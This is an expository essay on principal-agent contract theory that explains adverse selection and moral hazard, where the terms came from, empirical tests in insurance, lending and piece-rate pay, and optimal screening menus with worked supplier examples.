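# Moral hazard and adverse selection in principal-agent contracts, and how reward design differs

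## What adverse selection and moral hazard mean

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants another party, the agent, to act in her interest but lacks some of the agent's information. Patients rely on physicians in this way, shareholders on managers, and insurers on policyholders, who may not lock their doors. Economists classify these problems by what the principal cannot see. In adverse selection, she cannot see the agent's type, which is something the agent already knows about itself when the contract is signed, such as its costs, skill or health. In moral hazard, she cannot see the agent's actions after signing, such as how hard it works. Economists study what payments she should offer in each case and how much the missing information costs her.

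The terms "principal" and "agent" cover more than employment. In *The Economics of Agency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1984) counted a careless driver as an agent and the person the driver injures as the principal, because the injury can be observed but the driver's care cannot. He admitted that this is an odd use of language. The principal is whoever sets the payments, and the agent is whoever responds to them.

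### The contract and the order of moves

In this theory, a contract is a payment rule that the principal fixes in advance and that depends only on what she can observe. Arrow writes it as a function s(x), where x is the amount the agent's work brings in. The agent receives s(x) and the principal keeps x − s(x). The principal therefore chooses a whole payment schedule rather than buying labour or output at a market price, and the agent sees the schedule before deciding what to do.

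"Observe" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech, because a court may have to enforce the payment. Eric Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, gives the example of a client who promises a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 for any other. The client can see how good the haircut is, but no court can rule on it, so the promise does not count as a contract.

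The principal first offers a contract, which the agent accepts or refuses. If the agent accepts, it then acts. Its action, usually together with luck, produces an outcome, and the principal pays what the contract prescribes for that outcome.

Rasmusen treats the take-it-or-leave-it offer, which seems to give the principal all the bargaining power, as a modelling convenience. It can stand in for a market in which many agents compete for one principal, and a modeller who wants a stronger agent can raise the agent's payoff from refusing. In many models, bargaining power also has no effect on the agent's effort. In one of Rasmusen's examples, output is worth 100·log(1 + e) for effort e, and the worker's payoff is the wage minus e². Effort is about 6.6 whether the employer or the worker makes the offer, and only the split of the gains differs. Bargaining power does affect effort when money matters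 less to the worker the more of it he has. If the logarithm of the wage replaces the wage in the worker's payoff, effort drops from 0.77 to 0.63 when the worker makes the offer, because a better-paid worker gives up some of the money to work less.

### The basic terms

A homeowner hiring a painter can illustrate the remaining terms. Two coats cost the painter 200 and one coat costs him 150, counting materials, labour and the other jobs he turns down. The homeowner wants two coats, but once the paint is dry she cannot tell whether he applied one or two.

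The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. The painter's average pay for two coats must reach 200, or he goes elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by making the choice intended for that agent as by making any other. A flat fee of 200 violates it, since a painter who skips a coat keeps an extra 50. Suppose the homeowner instead pays 110 at once and another 100 if the paint survives the winter, which happens with probability 0.9 after two coats and 0.3 after one. Two coats then bring in 110 + 90 = 200 on average and cost the painter 200, so the participation constraint holds. One coat brings in 110 + 30 = 140 on average and costs him 150, so the incentive constraint holds too.

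Let V be the value the agent puts on money, W(a) the burden of action a, ū the agent's payoff from refusing, and a* the action the principal wants. Let E be the average over the outcomes an action may lead to.

- Participation: E[V(s(x)) | a*] − W(a*) ≥ ū
- Incentive: E[V(s(x)) | a*] − W(a*) ≥ E[V(s(x)) | a] − W(a), for every other action a

When the principal cannot see the agent's type, the incentive constraint applies to the agent's choice of contract instead of the choice of action. She offers a menu of contracts from which the agent picks one, and each type must do at least as well with the contract meant for it as with any contract meant for another type. Many texts call the participation constraint "individual rationality". Arrow and Rasmusen both dislike that name. Rasmusen's objection is that every constraint in such models requires people to be rational.

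The first best is the outcome the principal would choose if nothing were hidden. A homeowner who could watch the painter all day would get her two coats for 200. The delayed payment achieves the same thing at the same average cost, but only because this painter cares only about his average pay. A painter who disliked having his pay depend on the weather would ask for a higher average.

Rent is what the agent gets beyond the least it would accept. If quick painters would accept as little as 150 for two coats, but the homeowner cannot tell which painters are quick, paying everyone 200 gives each quick painter a rent of 50. The prior is the probability distribution over types that the principal is assumed to know. For example, the homeowner may know that one painter in three is quick without knowing whether she has hired one.

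### Hidden before signing, hidden after

Adverse selection arises, for example, when a supplier knows before signing a contract whether its production cost is low or high, but the manufacturer ordering the parts does not. The manufacturer can count and inspect every part, so she observes everything the supplier does. She may still overpay, because a low-cost supplier gains by pretending its cost is high.

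Suppose an employer knows exactly how able her worker is but cannot watch him work. When they sign the contract, both know the same things, but afterwards only the worker knows how much effort he chooses to make. This is moral hazard, and it does harm only if the employer cannot infer his effort from the outcome. Arrow states that if effort alone determined output, the employer could work out the effort from the output and pay accordingly. She has a problem when a bad month could be due to either laziness or bad luck.

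Rasmusen describes a third case, between the two, in which nobody knows a worker's ability at first, and the worker then discovers it on the job but the employer does not. The information is private, as in adverse selection, but the worker gets it after signing the contract, as in moral hazard.

| Stage | Adverse selection | Information learned after signing | Moral hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | The agent knows its type and the principal does not | Both sides know the same things | Both sides know the same things |
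| Offer and acceptance | The agent decides with its private knowledge in hand | The agent decides without it | The agent has no private knowledge to use |
| After signing | The agent delivers in plain view | The agent learns something the principal cannot see, then reports it or acts on it | The agent chooses an action the principal cannot see, then chance affects the result |

When the agent learns its private information affects which contracts it will accept. Suppose the painter's cost is 200 if the boards under the old paint are sound and 400 if they are rotten, with equal chances. A painter who has not yet scraped the wall will sign for a fee of 300, since that breaks even on average. A painter who inspected the wall last week and found rot will refuse the same fee. If the agent has private knowledge before signing, the contract must satisfy each type separately. If the agent signs without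 that knowledge and cannot walk out later, the contract needs to satisfy it only on average. The incentive constraint applies in both cases, because a painter who is paid extra for rotten boards will report rot even when the boards are sound if the homeowner cannot check.

Economists do not agree on what to call the middle case. Rasmusen calls it "moral hazard with hidden knowledge" because the two sides start out equally informed. He notes that the game theorist Roger Myerson would instead use "moral hazard" for wrong actions and "adverse selection" for misreported information, regardless of when the agent learned it. It seems safest to describe the case by when the agent learns the information, without using either label.

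### Where the names came from

Both names come from insurance. Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traced "moral hazard" to nineteenth-century fire insurers. The earliest use he found is in an American underwriting guide of 1862, which defined it as danger arising from "motives to destroy property by fire, or permit its destruction". An 1867 manual instructed agents of the Aetna insurance company to consider the moral hazard first, by asking whether the applicant's habits were good, whether he had been trying to sell out, and whether his stock was old and unsaleable. Some of these questions concern the sort of person who is applying, and others concern what a policy might tempt him to do. The insurers' term therefore covered both of the problems that economists later separated. Their remedy was also blunter than those in contract theory, because they usually refused to insure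 people of bad character at all, whereas they would insure a wooden building at a higher price.

The term "moral hazard" entered the economics of health insurance in 1963, when Arrow used it to describe how insured people consume more care for a given illness than uninsured people do. Grignon, Hurley and colleagues, in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, recount the dispute that followed. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that the extra demand was a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", in a passage that Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* reproduces. The cost of one more visit to the doctor is spread across everyone who buys the same insurance, so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that complete insurance may not be the best arrangement even for people who dislike risk, and Arrow agreed in print.

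Medical care is an awkward founding example of moral hazard, though. The insurer sees the treatment, since it pays the bill, but it cannot see how ill the patient was. The severity of the illness looks more like private information learned after signing the contract than like a hidden action.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used "adverse selection", a term already in insurance textbooks, to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. As the premium rises, the people who still want a policy are increasingly those who expect to need it, so the insurer's costs rise too. In a 1956 survey he cites, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital coverage, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65. These figures are consistent with his account but don't prove it. Most medical insurance was group insurance, which Akerlof links to employment, so some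 people may have lost coverage simply because they retired.

In his used-car model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars must have the same price, p. For any p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than p. Above 2, all the cars are for sale, but their average worth to a buyer is only 1.5, so no car sells at any price. A principal who can offer a menu of contracts instead of a single price can often do better.

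Economists still used the terms loosely at this time. In a footnote, Akerlof distinguished a strict sense of "moral hazard" from a broader one that included adverse selection. Arrow fixed the meanings in a 1984 paper by labelling moral hazard "hidden action" and adverse selection "hidden information". He remarked that the insurance terms apply only to special cases. Some later economists read this as a retreat from the word "moral", but Grignon and colleagues point out that Arrow called the new labels broader and did not say they were better. The old names have survived, and most of the literature uses both pairs.

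Outside economics, "moral hazard" has a vaguer meaning. Paul Solman, writing for PBS, explained it as the danger that protected people take more risk, such as driving too fast because they are wearing a seatbelt. That example involves no principal, payment or contract. Newspaper columns often also use the phrase to draw a policy conclusion, that cushioning people against misfortune produces more misfortune. Baker objects that this conclusion needs extra premises, including that money fully makes up for a loss and that the people who suffer losses control whether they happen. Both premises may be false for an injured factory worker.

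### The assumptions of the standard model

The usual contract models rely on six assumptions. Some reward design problems, in which a principal adds payments to an agent's own reward function, satisfy only some of them.

1. The principal knows which types are possible, and there are usually finitely many. Arrow's example is a public utility with exactly two kinds of customer, high demanders and low demanders.

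2. She knows the prior. The utility knows what share of its customers are high demanders, though it cannot pick them out. Without a prior, "the contract with the highest expected profit" does not refer to anything, and the principal needs some other standard for choosing.

3. She knows every action open to the agent and how likely each outcome is after each action. Rasmusen has investors backing a theatre producer who may embezzle. An honest producer brings in either −100 or +500, and a thief either −100 or +100. A revenue of +100 is therefore proof of theft, and the investors can deter it by paying a flat wage in every other case and imposing a harsh penalty in that one. If the producer knew of a way to steal that left +500 on the books, and the investors had never thought of it, the contract would be useless.

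4. The agent picks its best option, and when two options are equally good it picks the one the principal prefers. The painter above gains exactly nothing by signing, and the model has him sign. In small models the second half of this assumption is mostly tidiness, because a penny more would settle the matter. It does guarantee that a best contract exists. If the painter refused at 200 and accepted anything higher, there would be no lowest acceptable fee.

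5. The principal cannot go back on her offer. Once the work is done she would rather not pay for it, and once a supplier has revealed a low cost she would like to cut the price. An agent that foresees this will hide what it knows. Arrow describes production units in a planned economy that conceal how much they could make, since an easier target makes for an easier life.

6. The agent is free to refuse. This is what gives the participation constraint its force, and it does not hold everywhere that economists use the model. Rasmusen's list of applications includes society as the principal and a criminal as the agent, with the number of robberies as the hidden action. The criminal never signed anything.

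## Finding out which of the two is present

An insurer may notice that customers with generous policies cost her more than the rest. Bad drivers may be choosing the generous policies, in which case a well-designed menu of policies can help. Or the generous policies may be making drivers careless, in which case she should leave each driver with part of the cost of an accident. But if drivers take the same care whatever their cover, making them all pay the first part of every claim exposes them to risk without preventing any accidents.

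The same choice arises in lending. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) suggest loan guarantees, shared credit information and better screening if the problem is the borrower's type. If the problem is the borrower's effort, they suggest changing the laws on liability and wage deductions, or rewarding on-time repayment.

### The positive-correlation test

Hidden types and hidden effort both imply that people with more insurance claim more. Economists use this shared prediction to test whether either problem is present. They have to compare customers who look alike to the insurer, because she can already adjust her prices for the differences she sees.

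Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié published the best-known version of the test in 2000, using French car insurance. French drivers must insure against damage to others, and they can add comprehensive cover for damage they cause to their own cars. Let y = 1 if a driver buys comprehensive cover, let z = 1 if the driver makes at least one claim for an accident that was the driver's fault, and let x be everything the insurer knows about the driver and the car. The correlation is

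ρ(x) = [P(y=1 and z=1 | x) − P(y=1 | x)·P(z=1 | x)] / √[P(y=1 | x)·P(y=0 | x)·P(z=1 | x)·P(z=0 | x)]

The top line shows how much more often comprehensive cover and a claim occur together than they would by chance alone. Either moral hazard or adverse selection should make this difference positive.

*Testing for Asymmetric Information with Neural Networks* (Maliar and Salanié, 2022) gives the raw counts for 6,330 drivers from the same 1989 survey, all licensed for a year or less.

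| Cover | Drivers | Drivers with an at-fault claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory only | 3,996 | 301 | 7.5% |
| Comprehensive | 2,334 | 132 | 5.7% |

The drivers with more cover claimed less, with a correlation of about −0.04 in these counts. But the table combines drivers whom the insurer can tell apart. For instance, owners of old cars seldom buy comprehensive cover, and they may also have more accidents for reasons the insurer has already factored into their premiums.

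Chiappori and Salanié predicted each driver's choice of cover and chance of a claim from what the insurer knew, then checked whether the errors in the two predictions were related. They also estimated the two prediction equations jointly. In a third test, they grouped drivers by a few yes-or-no characteristics and looked for a relationship between cover and claims within each group. They found no evidence of a positive correlation.

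Their controls may have been too crude. The nine variables that insurers called most important can combine in more than 2.5 million ways, so hardly any two drivers in the sample match on all nine, yet the original regressions used only 55 terms. Maliar and Salanié (2024), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, repeated the test with neural networks, which can capture complicated combinations of characteristics. They again found only a small correlation, and two other machine-learning methods gave similar results. The null result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the simple regressions.

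Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, extended the prediction of a positive correlation between coverage and risk to more general competitive markets, and found one in a French dataset. Cohen and Siegelman's literature review, *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, concluded that the correlation appears in only some markets and pools of policies.

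### What a null result leaves open

A correlation near zero is evidence against a large problem of either kind, if nothing else lowers the correlation. The French evidence comes from new drivers, who may not yet know much more than the insurer about how well they drive. It also compares only compulsory with comprehensive cover. Every driver in the sample had some insurance, so the data cannot show how carefully people would drive with none.

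Differences in attitudes to risk can also hide a real problem. Suppose 1,000 drivers look identical to the insurer, and half of them buy comprehensive cover. Of those 500, 250 know they drive badly and have a 10 per cent chance of an accident, while the other 250 are worriers who drive carefully and have a 4 per cent chance. The 500 drivers with basic cover each have a 7 per cent chance. Both groups have an accident rate of 7 per cent, so the correlation between cover and accidents is zero, even though the bad drivers know something the insurer does not. Gan, Huang and Mayer, in *A Simple Test of Private Information in the Insurance Markets with Heterogeneous Insurance Demand*, propose a test that allows for such differences and apply it to long-term care insurance, where earlier researchers had direct evidence of private information.

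De Meza and Webb (2017), in *False diagnoses*, also point out a puzzle in the logic of the test. Under the standard assumptions, if insurers and customers knew the same things, everyone would buy full cover, so there would be no customers with low cover to compare. The cost of processing claims could explain why some people buy less, but de Meza and Webb show that the existing tests fail once the model includes such costs.

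A positive correlation is easier to interpret, but either problem could have produced it. Following the same drivers over several years can help tell the two apart. Where each at-fault claim raises later premiums by more than the last, a driver who has just had an accident has more to lose from another one. That driver should become more careful if effort matters, but will drive the same as before if only types matter.

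### Changing the terms after people have accepted

A cleaner method separates the terms people accept from the terms they then face. Karlan and Zinman did this with a South African lender that made small loans, typically for four months, at about 200 per cent a year. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients, offering each a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these, 5,028 applied and 4,348 received loans.

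The lender's software revealed the actual interest rate only after a client had applied and a loan officer had approved the loan. This rate was lower than the advertised rate in 41 per cent of cases and never higher. The lender also told 47 per cent of the clients that they could keep the same rate on any further loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. This gave them a reason to repay without changing the instalments on the current loan.

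| What differed between borrowers | What was the same | Problem under test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised rate | Rate charged | Hidden information | More default at higher rates in all eight regressions, but never statistically significant |
| Rate charged | Advertised rate | Hidden action | More default at higher rates in seven of eight regressions, with one marginally significant |
| Promise of a low rate on future loans | Advertised rate and rate charged | Hidden action | 13 to 21 per cent less default, depending on the measure |

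The surprise seems to have worked. The hidden rates were unrelated to who applied or whom the loan officers approved, and no approved client turned the loan down.

Most of the evidence for moral hazard comes from the promise about future loans. The rate on the current loan had a much weaker effect. In the one marginally significant result, cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the number of months in arrears by about 3 per cent. Karlan and Zinman conclude that moral hazard accounts for perhaps 13 to 21 per cent of default. That range covers only the default that this promise removed, and a stronger incentive might have removed more.

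The evidence on adverse selection is weak partly because everyone who received a letter had borrowed before and repaid well, so the lender had already weeded out many bad risks. First-time borrowers defaulted about twice as often as repeat borrowers. The lender tried to reach new clients, but 3,000 letters to one purchased mailing list produced a single borrower, and 5,000 letters to another produced two responses.

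The advertised rate may attract some people because they have risky plans and others because they expect to put little effort into repaying. Karlan and Zinman's design measures the combined effect, and the two effects could partly cancel out. Their failure to find a significant effect therefore does not show that borrowers had no relevant private information.

### More effort, or different workers?

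When employers introduce pay for results, output may rise because each worker tries harder or because better workers join and stay. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. During 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 for each window fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months.

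Lazear compared all installers on the two pay systems, controlling for month and year, and estimated that piece rates raised output by 36 per cent. When he compared each installer's own output under the two systems, the gain was 20 per cent. He attributed that 20 per cent to incentives and the rest of the gain mainly to changes in who worked there.

These figures come from regressions of the logarithm of output, and the draft reports the coefficients directly as percentages. A coefficient of 0.36 means a rise of e^0.36 − 1, or about 43 per cent, and a coefficient of 0.20 means about 22 per cent. This probably explains why the published version, Lazear (2000), gives the total gain as 44 per cent. By either calculation, roughly half of the gain came from the same people producing more.

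Paid sick hours fell by almost 60 per cent after the change, mainly because the installers who took the most sick leave had left and the company had replaced them with people who took less. When Lazear compared each worker's sick leave before and after the change, the effect almost disappeared. Someone looking only at the overall average could mistake the fall for a response to the new incentive.

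The evidence that piece rates attracted better recruits is less direct. Installers hired after the change fitted 3.00 windows a day under piece rates, compared with 3.17 for those hired earlier. Lazear argues that the newcomers were more productive after adjusting for experience, so the conclusion depends on that adjustment. He has firmer evidence that piece rates made productive installers less likely to leave, relative to unproductive ones.

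Safelite introduced piece rates in lower-wage areas first, not in random order, and new managers had arrived shortly before the reform. Comparing workers with themselves removes fixed differences between people, and the month and year controls remove changes that affected the whole company, but neither removes the effect of a local change that coincided with the new pay. The gain grew with time on piece rates, so it does not look like a brief reaction to novelty. But the 20 per cent estimate comes from people who worked under both systems, and those who left early might have responded less.

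Safelite also had enough information about output, because its computers counted every window. The study shows that pay affects both effort and the make-up of the workforce, but it does not show how much the company lost by being unable to watch its installers.

Sorting can also go the other way. In *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, Jack describes an experiment with casual workers in rural Malawi. It first established the lowest piece rate each worker would accept, then randomly varied the rate each received. Higher rates raised output but did not attract more productive workers. Among men, those who would work only for higher rates were less productive on average. An employer there who copied Safelite could expect more effort but not a better workforce.

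### Choosing a contract by how one will respond to it

All these designs treat the agent's type as separate from its response to incentives, which may be wrong. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues found in *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* that people choose insurance partly by how much they expect it to change their behaviour.

In their model, a person's yearly medical spending is

m = λ + ω(1 − c)

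where λ is what the person would spend without insurance, c is the share of the bill the person pays, and ω is the extra spending that full insurance would cause. Someone with λ = $4,000 and ω = $1,000 spends $4,000 uninsured, $4,900 when paying a tenth of the bill, and $5,000 when fully insured. Einav and colleagues call ω "moral hazard", as health economists usually do, though they concede that it is closer to hidden information.

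If two people have the same λ, the one with the larger ω gains more from full insurance, will pay more for it, and costs the insurer more. The insurer therefore faces adverse selection even if everyone is equally healthy.

Einav and colleagues estimated the model using 2003 and 2004 records for 4,477 employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer. The company was introducing new health plans but could offer them to unionised workers only when their union's contract expired, so workers in different unions faced different plans at the same time. The average λ was about $4,340 and the average ω about $1,330, but ω varied widely, with a standard deviation of about $3,200.

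This variation affected the choice between a plan that paid from the first dollar and one that required a family to pay the first $3,000. People at the 90th percentile of ω were 23 percentage points less likely to choose the second plan than people at the 10th. The corresponding gap for expected health spending was 24 points, so the two motives mattered about equally.

An employer who relied on a randomised experiment could therefore overestimate how much such a plan would reduce spending. Moving everyone to it would reduce spending by an average of $348 a person. But if it were priced so that only 10 per cent chose it, those people would cut their spending by just over $130 each, because the people most willing to give up cover are those whose spending depends on it least. Random assignment gives a clean estimate of the average response, but it doesn't show how the people who would choose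 the plan would respond.

These estimates depend heavily on the model. Fewer than a fifth of the employees had moved to the new plans by 2004, and simple before-and-after comparisons between unions were imprecise. The model also predicted that 76 per cent of those offered the new plans would choose the most generous one, but 65 per cent did.

With that caution, the model gives a rough value for each remedy. If insurers could set each employee's premium using everything the employee knew, the benefit would be about $52 per employee a year. If they could refuse to pay for the extra treatment that insurance causes, it would be about $490. The two remedies overlap, because about $34 of the $52 comes from pricing ω alone. Charging patients more for the kinds of treatment they can most easily forgo, which insurers usually do to limit moral hazard, could therefore also reduce adverse selection.

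## Writing a contract when the agent's type is hidden

A manufacturer who does not know her supplier's cost can offer a menu of contracts and learn the cost from the supplier's choice. Economists call this screening. The simplest model has one supplier and two possible costs with a known prior over them, and most of the general results appear in it.

Suppose q parts are worth 10q − q²/2 to the manufacturer, so one more part is worth about 10 − q. The supplier's unit cost is 1 or 2, each with probability 1/2. The supplier knows its cost before the manufacturer makes an offer, and it earns nothing if it refuses.

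If she knew the cost too, she would order parts until the value of one more fell to the cost of making it. The first best is therefore 9 parts from a low-cost supplier and 8 from a high-cost one. She would pay the supplier's cost, 9 or 16, and keep a profit of 40.5 or 32, which averages 36.25.

If she offered those two contracts as a menu, both types would choose the second. A low-cost supplier earns nothing from making 9 parts for 9, but it earns 16 − 8 = 8 by claiming a high cost and making 8 parts for 16. Her profit would therefore never exceed 32.

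### The four constraints, and the two that bind

Let q₁ and t₁ be the quantity and payment meant for the supplier with unit cost 1, and q₂ and t₂ those meant for the supplier with unit cost 2. The menu must satisfy four constraints:

- Participation, low cost: t₁ − q₁ ≥ 0
- Participation, high cost: t₂ − 2q₂ ≥ 0
- Incentive, low cost: t₁ − q₁ ≥ t₂ − q₂
- Incentive, high cost: t₂ − 2q₂ ≥ t₁ − 2q₁

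Laffont and Martimort (2001) recommend guessing which constraints bind, meaning that they hold with equality at the best menu, and checking the others at the end. Their textbook, *The Theory of Incentives I*, uses a basic model of the same form. The guess is easier in terms of rents, which are U₁ = t₁ − q₁ for the low-cost supplier and U₂ = t₂ − 2q₂ for the high-cost supplier. A low-cost supplier that takes the other contract earns U₂ + q₂, because it makes each of the q₂ parts for 1 less than a high-cost supplier would. A high-cost supplier that takes the other contract earns U₁ − q₁. The incentive constraints are therefore U₁ ≥ U₂ + q₂ and U₂ ≥ U₁ − q₁.

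The low-cost supplier's participation constraint is redundant, because if the high-cost supplier at least breaks even, a low-cost supplier that chooses the same contract earns more. The low-cost supplier's incentive constraint must bind, since otherwise the manufacturer could reduce t₁ without changing anyone's choice. The high-cost supplier's participation constraint must also bind, since otherwise the manufacturer could reduce both payments by the same amount. So U₂ = 0 and U₁ = q₂, and the high-cost supplier's incentive constraint reduces to q₁ ≥ q₂.

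### Solving the supplier example

The manufacturer's expected profit is the average value of the parts, minus their cost, minus the supplier's rent. After substituting U₂ = 0 and U₁ = q₂, it is

½(9q₁ − q₁²/2) + ½(8q₂ − q₂²/2) − ½q₂

Setting the derivative for each quantity to zero gives 9 − q₁ = 0 and 8 − q₂ − 1 = 0, so q₁ = 9 and q₂ = 7. The high-cost supplier receives 14, which equals its cost. The low-cost supplier receives 16, which covers its cost of 9 plus a rent of 7. All four constraints hold, as the supplier's earnings from each possible choice show.

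| Supplier | Makes 9 parts for 16 | Makes 7 parts for 14 | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 16 − 9 = 7 | 14 − 7 = 7 | 0 |
| High cost | 16 − 18 = −2 | 14 − 14 = 0 | 0 |

Her profit is 33.5 from a low-cost supplier and 31.5 from a high-cost one, or 32.5 on average, which is 3.75 below the first best. Only 0.25 of that 3.75 is waste, caused by ordering too few parts. The other 3.5 is the expected rent, which goes to the supplier.

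She could have avoided the waste by offering 17 for 9 parts and 16 for 8, which also satisfies every constraint but earns her only 32.25. Cutting the high-cost order from 8 to 7 loses 0.5 of value when the cost is high and saves 1 of rent when the cost is low, and both cases are equally likely. Cutting it again to 6 would lose a further 1.5 and save only 1. A small cut from the efficient quantity loses almost no value, because the last unit was barely worth making, while the saving in rent is proportional to the cut. *Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) makes the same argument for a seller facing two kinds of buyer.

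The manufacturer can get the same two contracts without mentioning types by posting a price of 2 for each of the first 7 parts and 1 for each of the next 2.

### The general formula and the role of the prior

For any two unit costs c₁ < c₂, let p be the probability of the low cost and S′(q) the value of one more unit. The same steps give

- S′(q₁) = c₁
- S′(q₂) = c₂ + [p/(1 − p)](c₂ − c₁)

The low-cost supplier makes the first-best quantity, which textbooks call "no distortion at the top". The rent depends only on q₂, so changing q₁ would waste value without saving any rent. The high-cost supplier makes less than the first-best quantity. The right-hand side of its equation is the virtual cost, which is the cost of making one more unit plus the extra rent the principal must then leave to the low-cost supplier.

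In the example, the virtual cost is 2 + p/(1 − p), so q₂ = 8 − p/(1 − p) until it reaches zero. The low-cost supplier's rent equals q₂.

| Probability of low cost | High-cost order, and low-cost rent | Expected rent | Expected profit | First-best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 7.75 | 1.55 | 32.13 | 33.70 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 3.50 | 32.50 | 36.25 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 4.00 | 33.00 | 37.67 |
| 4/5 | 4 | 3.20 | 34.00 | 38.80 |
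| 8/9 | 0 | 0 | 36.00 | 39.56 |

At a probability of 8/9, the virtual cost is 10, equal to the value of the first part. At this probability or higher, the manufacturer offers a single contract, 9 parts for a payment of 9, and a high-cost supplier gets no order even though trading with it would create a surplus of 32. This cut-off exists partly because the first part has a finite value. Laffont and Martimort show that the principal would always serve both types if the first unit were worth infinitely much and the agent had no fixed cost or outside income.

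Before the supplier learns its cost, its expected rent rises with the probability of a low cost until that probability reaches 2/3. Above 2/3, the manufacturer cuts the high-cost order so sharply that the expected rent falls.

The manufacturer's prior appears in her objective but in none of the four constraints, so a wrong prior makes her order the wrong quantities but does not lead anyone to misreport. If she believes the probability is 4/5 when it is really 1/2, she offers to pay 13 for 9 parts or 8 for 4 parts, and earns 30.25 instead of 32.5. Without a prior, she cannot compute a virtual cost. The same formulas also apply when p is the share of one type in a large population rather than a belief about one supplier, as Ray (2012) notes in *Microeconomics 2* for a seller and her customers.

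### Why one contract per type is enough

The revelation principle implies that the manufacturer cannot do better than the best two-contract menu by using a questionnaire, several rounds of haggling or a list of fifty contracts.

The manufacturer can replace any procedure that turns a supplier's message into a quantity and a payment, however elaborate, with a short menu of contracts. Low-cost and high-cost suppliers each have a best message, so the manufacturer can work out both messages and offer only the two contracts they lead to. A low-cost supplier will not want the contract meant for the high-cost one, because it could have obtained that contract in the original procedure by sending the other message and chose not to. The menu therefore produces the same trades as the original procedure, and with n types, n contracts are enough.

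Laffont and Martimort trace versions of this proof through several papers of the 1970s, beginning with Allan Gibbard's 1973 work on voting. The name first appeared in Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982).

A contract on the short menu could be a lottery over quantities, but that would not help here. The supplier's cost is proportional to quantity, so it cares only about the average, while the manufacturer gets less value from a random quantity than from the average quantity for certain.

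The principle also depends on her sticking to the original contract. Once a supplier has accepted 7 parts for 14, both sides know that its cost is 2. An eighth part would cost 2 and be worth 2.5, so both would agree to add it. But a low-cost supplier that expects this extra order will value the high-cost contract at 8 instead of 7, so she must pay it more to stop it from claiming a high cost. Ray points out that when the parties cannot rule out such renegotiation, the principal may do better by learning less about the agent's type.

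### The models this comes from

James Mirrlees used this kind of analysis in 1971 to study income tax, where the government sees what people earn but not how able they are. Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen applied it in 1978 to a firm choosing which quality levels of a product to sell, and Eric Maskin and John Riley used it in 1984 to model quantity discounts.

When the principal is a seller, the buyers who value the good most earn the rent. Suppose a product of quality q costs q²/2 to make and is worth 3q to half the buyers and 4q to the rest. The efficient qualities are 3 for the first group and 4 for the second. The seller's best menu offers quality 4 at a price of 14 and quality 2 at a price of 6. She lowers the quality of the cheaper version from 3 to 2 so that the buyers who value quality more will pay 14 for the better one.

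In Baron and Myerson's model, the principal is a regulator who sets a monopoly's price and subsidy according to the cost the firm reports. She counts the firm's profit in social welfare with a weight α, usually below 1. Laffont and Martimort show that the extra term in the virtual cost is then multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 1/2, the high-cost order in the supplier example would be 7.5, and with α = 1 it would be 8, the first best. The distortion therefore depends on how much the principal dislikes paying rent, as well as on hidden information.

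The principal also needs to be able to pay. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, remove the subsidies from Baron and Myerson's model and find conditions under which the best policy is to cap the firm's price.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each of the next three changes brings back the first-best quantities in the supplier example. Laffont and Martimort derive the general results.

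If the supplier signs before learning its cost, it will accept a contract that breaks even on average, so the manufacturer can offer 13.25 for 9 parts or 11.75 for 8. The supplier gains 4.25 if its cost turns out low and loses 4.25 if it turns out high, and it would not do better with the other option in either case. The manufacturer earns the full 36.25. This works only if the supplier is indifferent to risk and cannot walk away from a loss.

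**A low-cost supplier has better offers elsewhere.** If it could earn 8.5 from another customer, the manufacturer would have to pay it 17.5 for 9 parts. It would then not choose the high-cost order of 8 parts for 16, which would earn it only 8, so the manufacturer would have no reason to cut that order. Outside earnings below 7 don't change the contracts, because the low-cost supplier's rent already exceeds them. If outside earnings are above 9, the low-cost contract becomes so generous that a high-cost supplier wants it too, and the manufacturer orders more than 9 parts from the low-cost supplier to deter the high-cost one.

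**Evidence about the cost turns up later.** Suppose a public index of material prices indicates the right cost 80 per cent of the time. The manufacturer offers 9 for 9 parts. For 8 parts she offers 19 if the index indicates a high cost and 4 if it indicates a low one. A high-cost supplier breaks even on average with the 8-part contract, since 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0. A low-cost supplier would lose 1 on average with it, so it takes the 9-part contract and earns no rent. Weaker evidence would also work, as long as it was somewhat informative, but the fines would have to be larger. This result seems hard to rely on in practice, because few suppliers would sign a contract that might pay them 4 for parts that cost 16 to make.

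### More types, and a continuum

Suppose the supplier's unit cost is 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. There are now six incentive constraints, but only two bind. They make each of the two cheaper types indifferent between its own contract and the one meant for the next more expensive type. This simplification depends on the single-crossing (or Spence–Mirrlees) condition, which here means that a cheaper supplier always needs less extra pay to make one more part, no matter how many it already makes.

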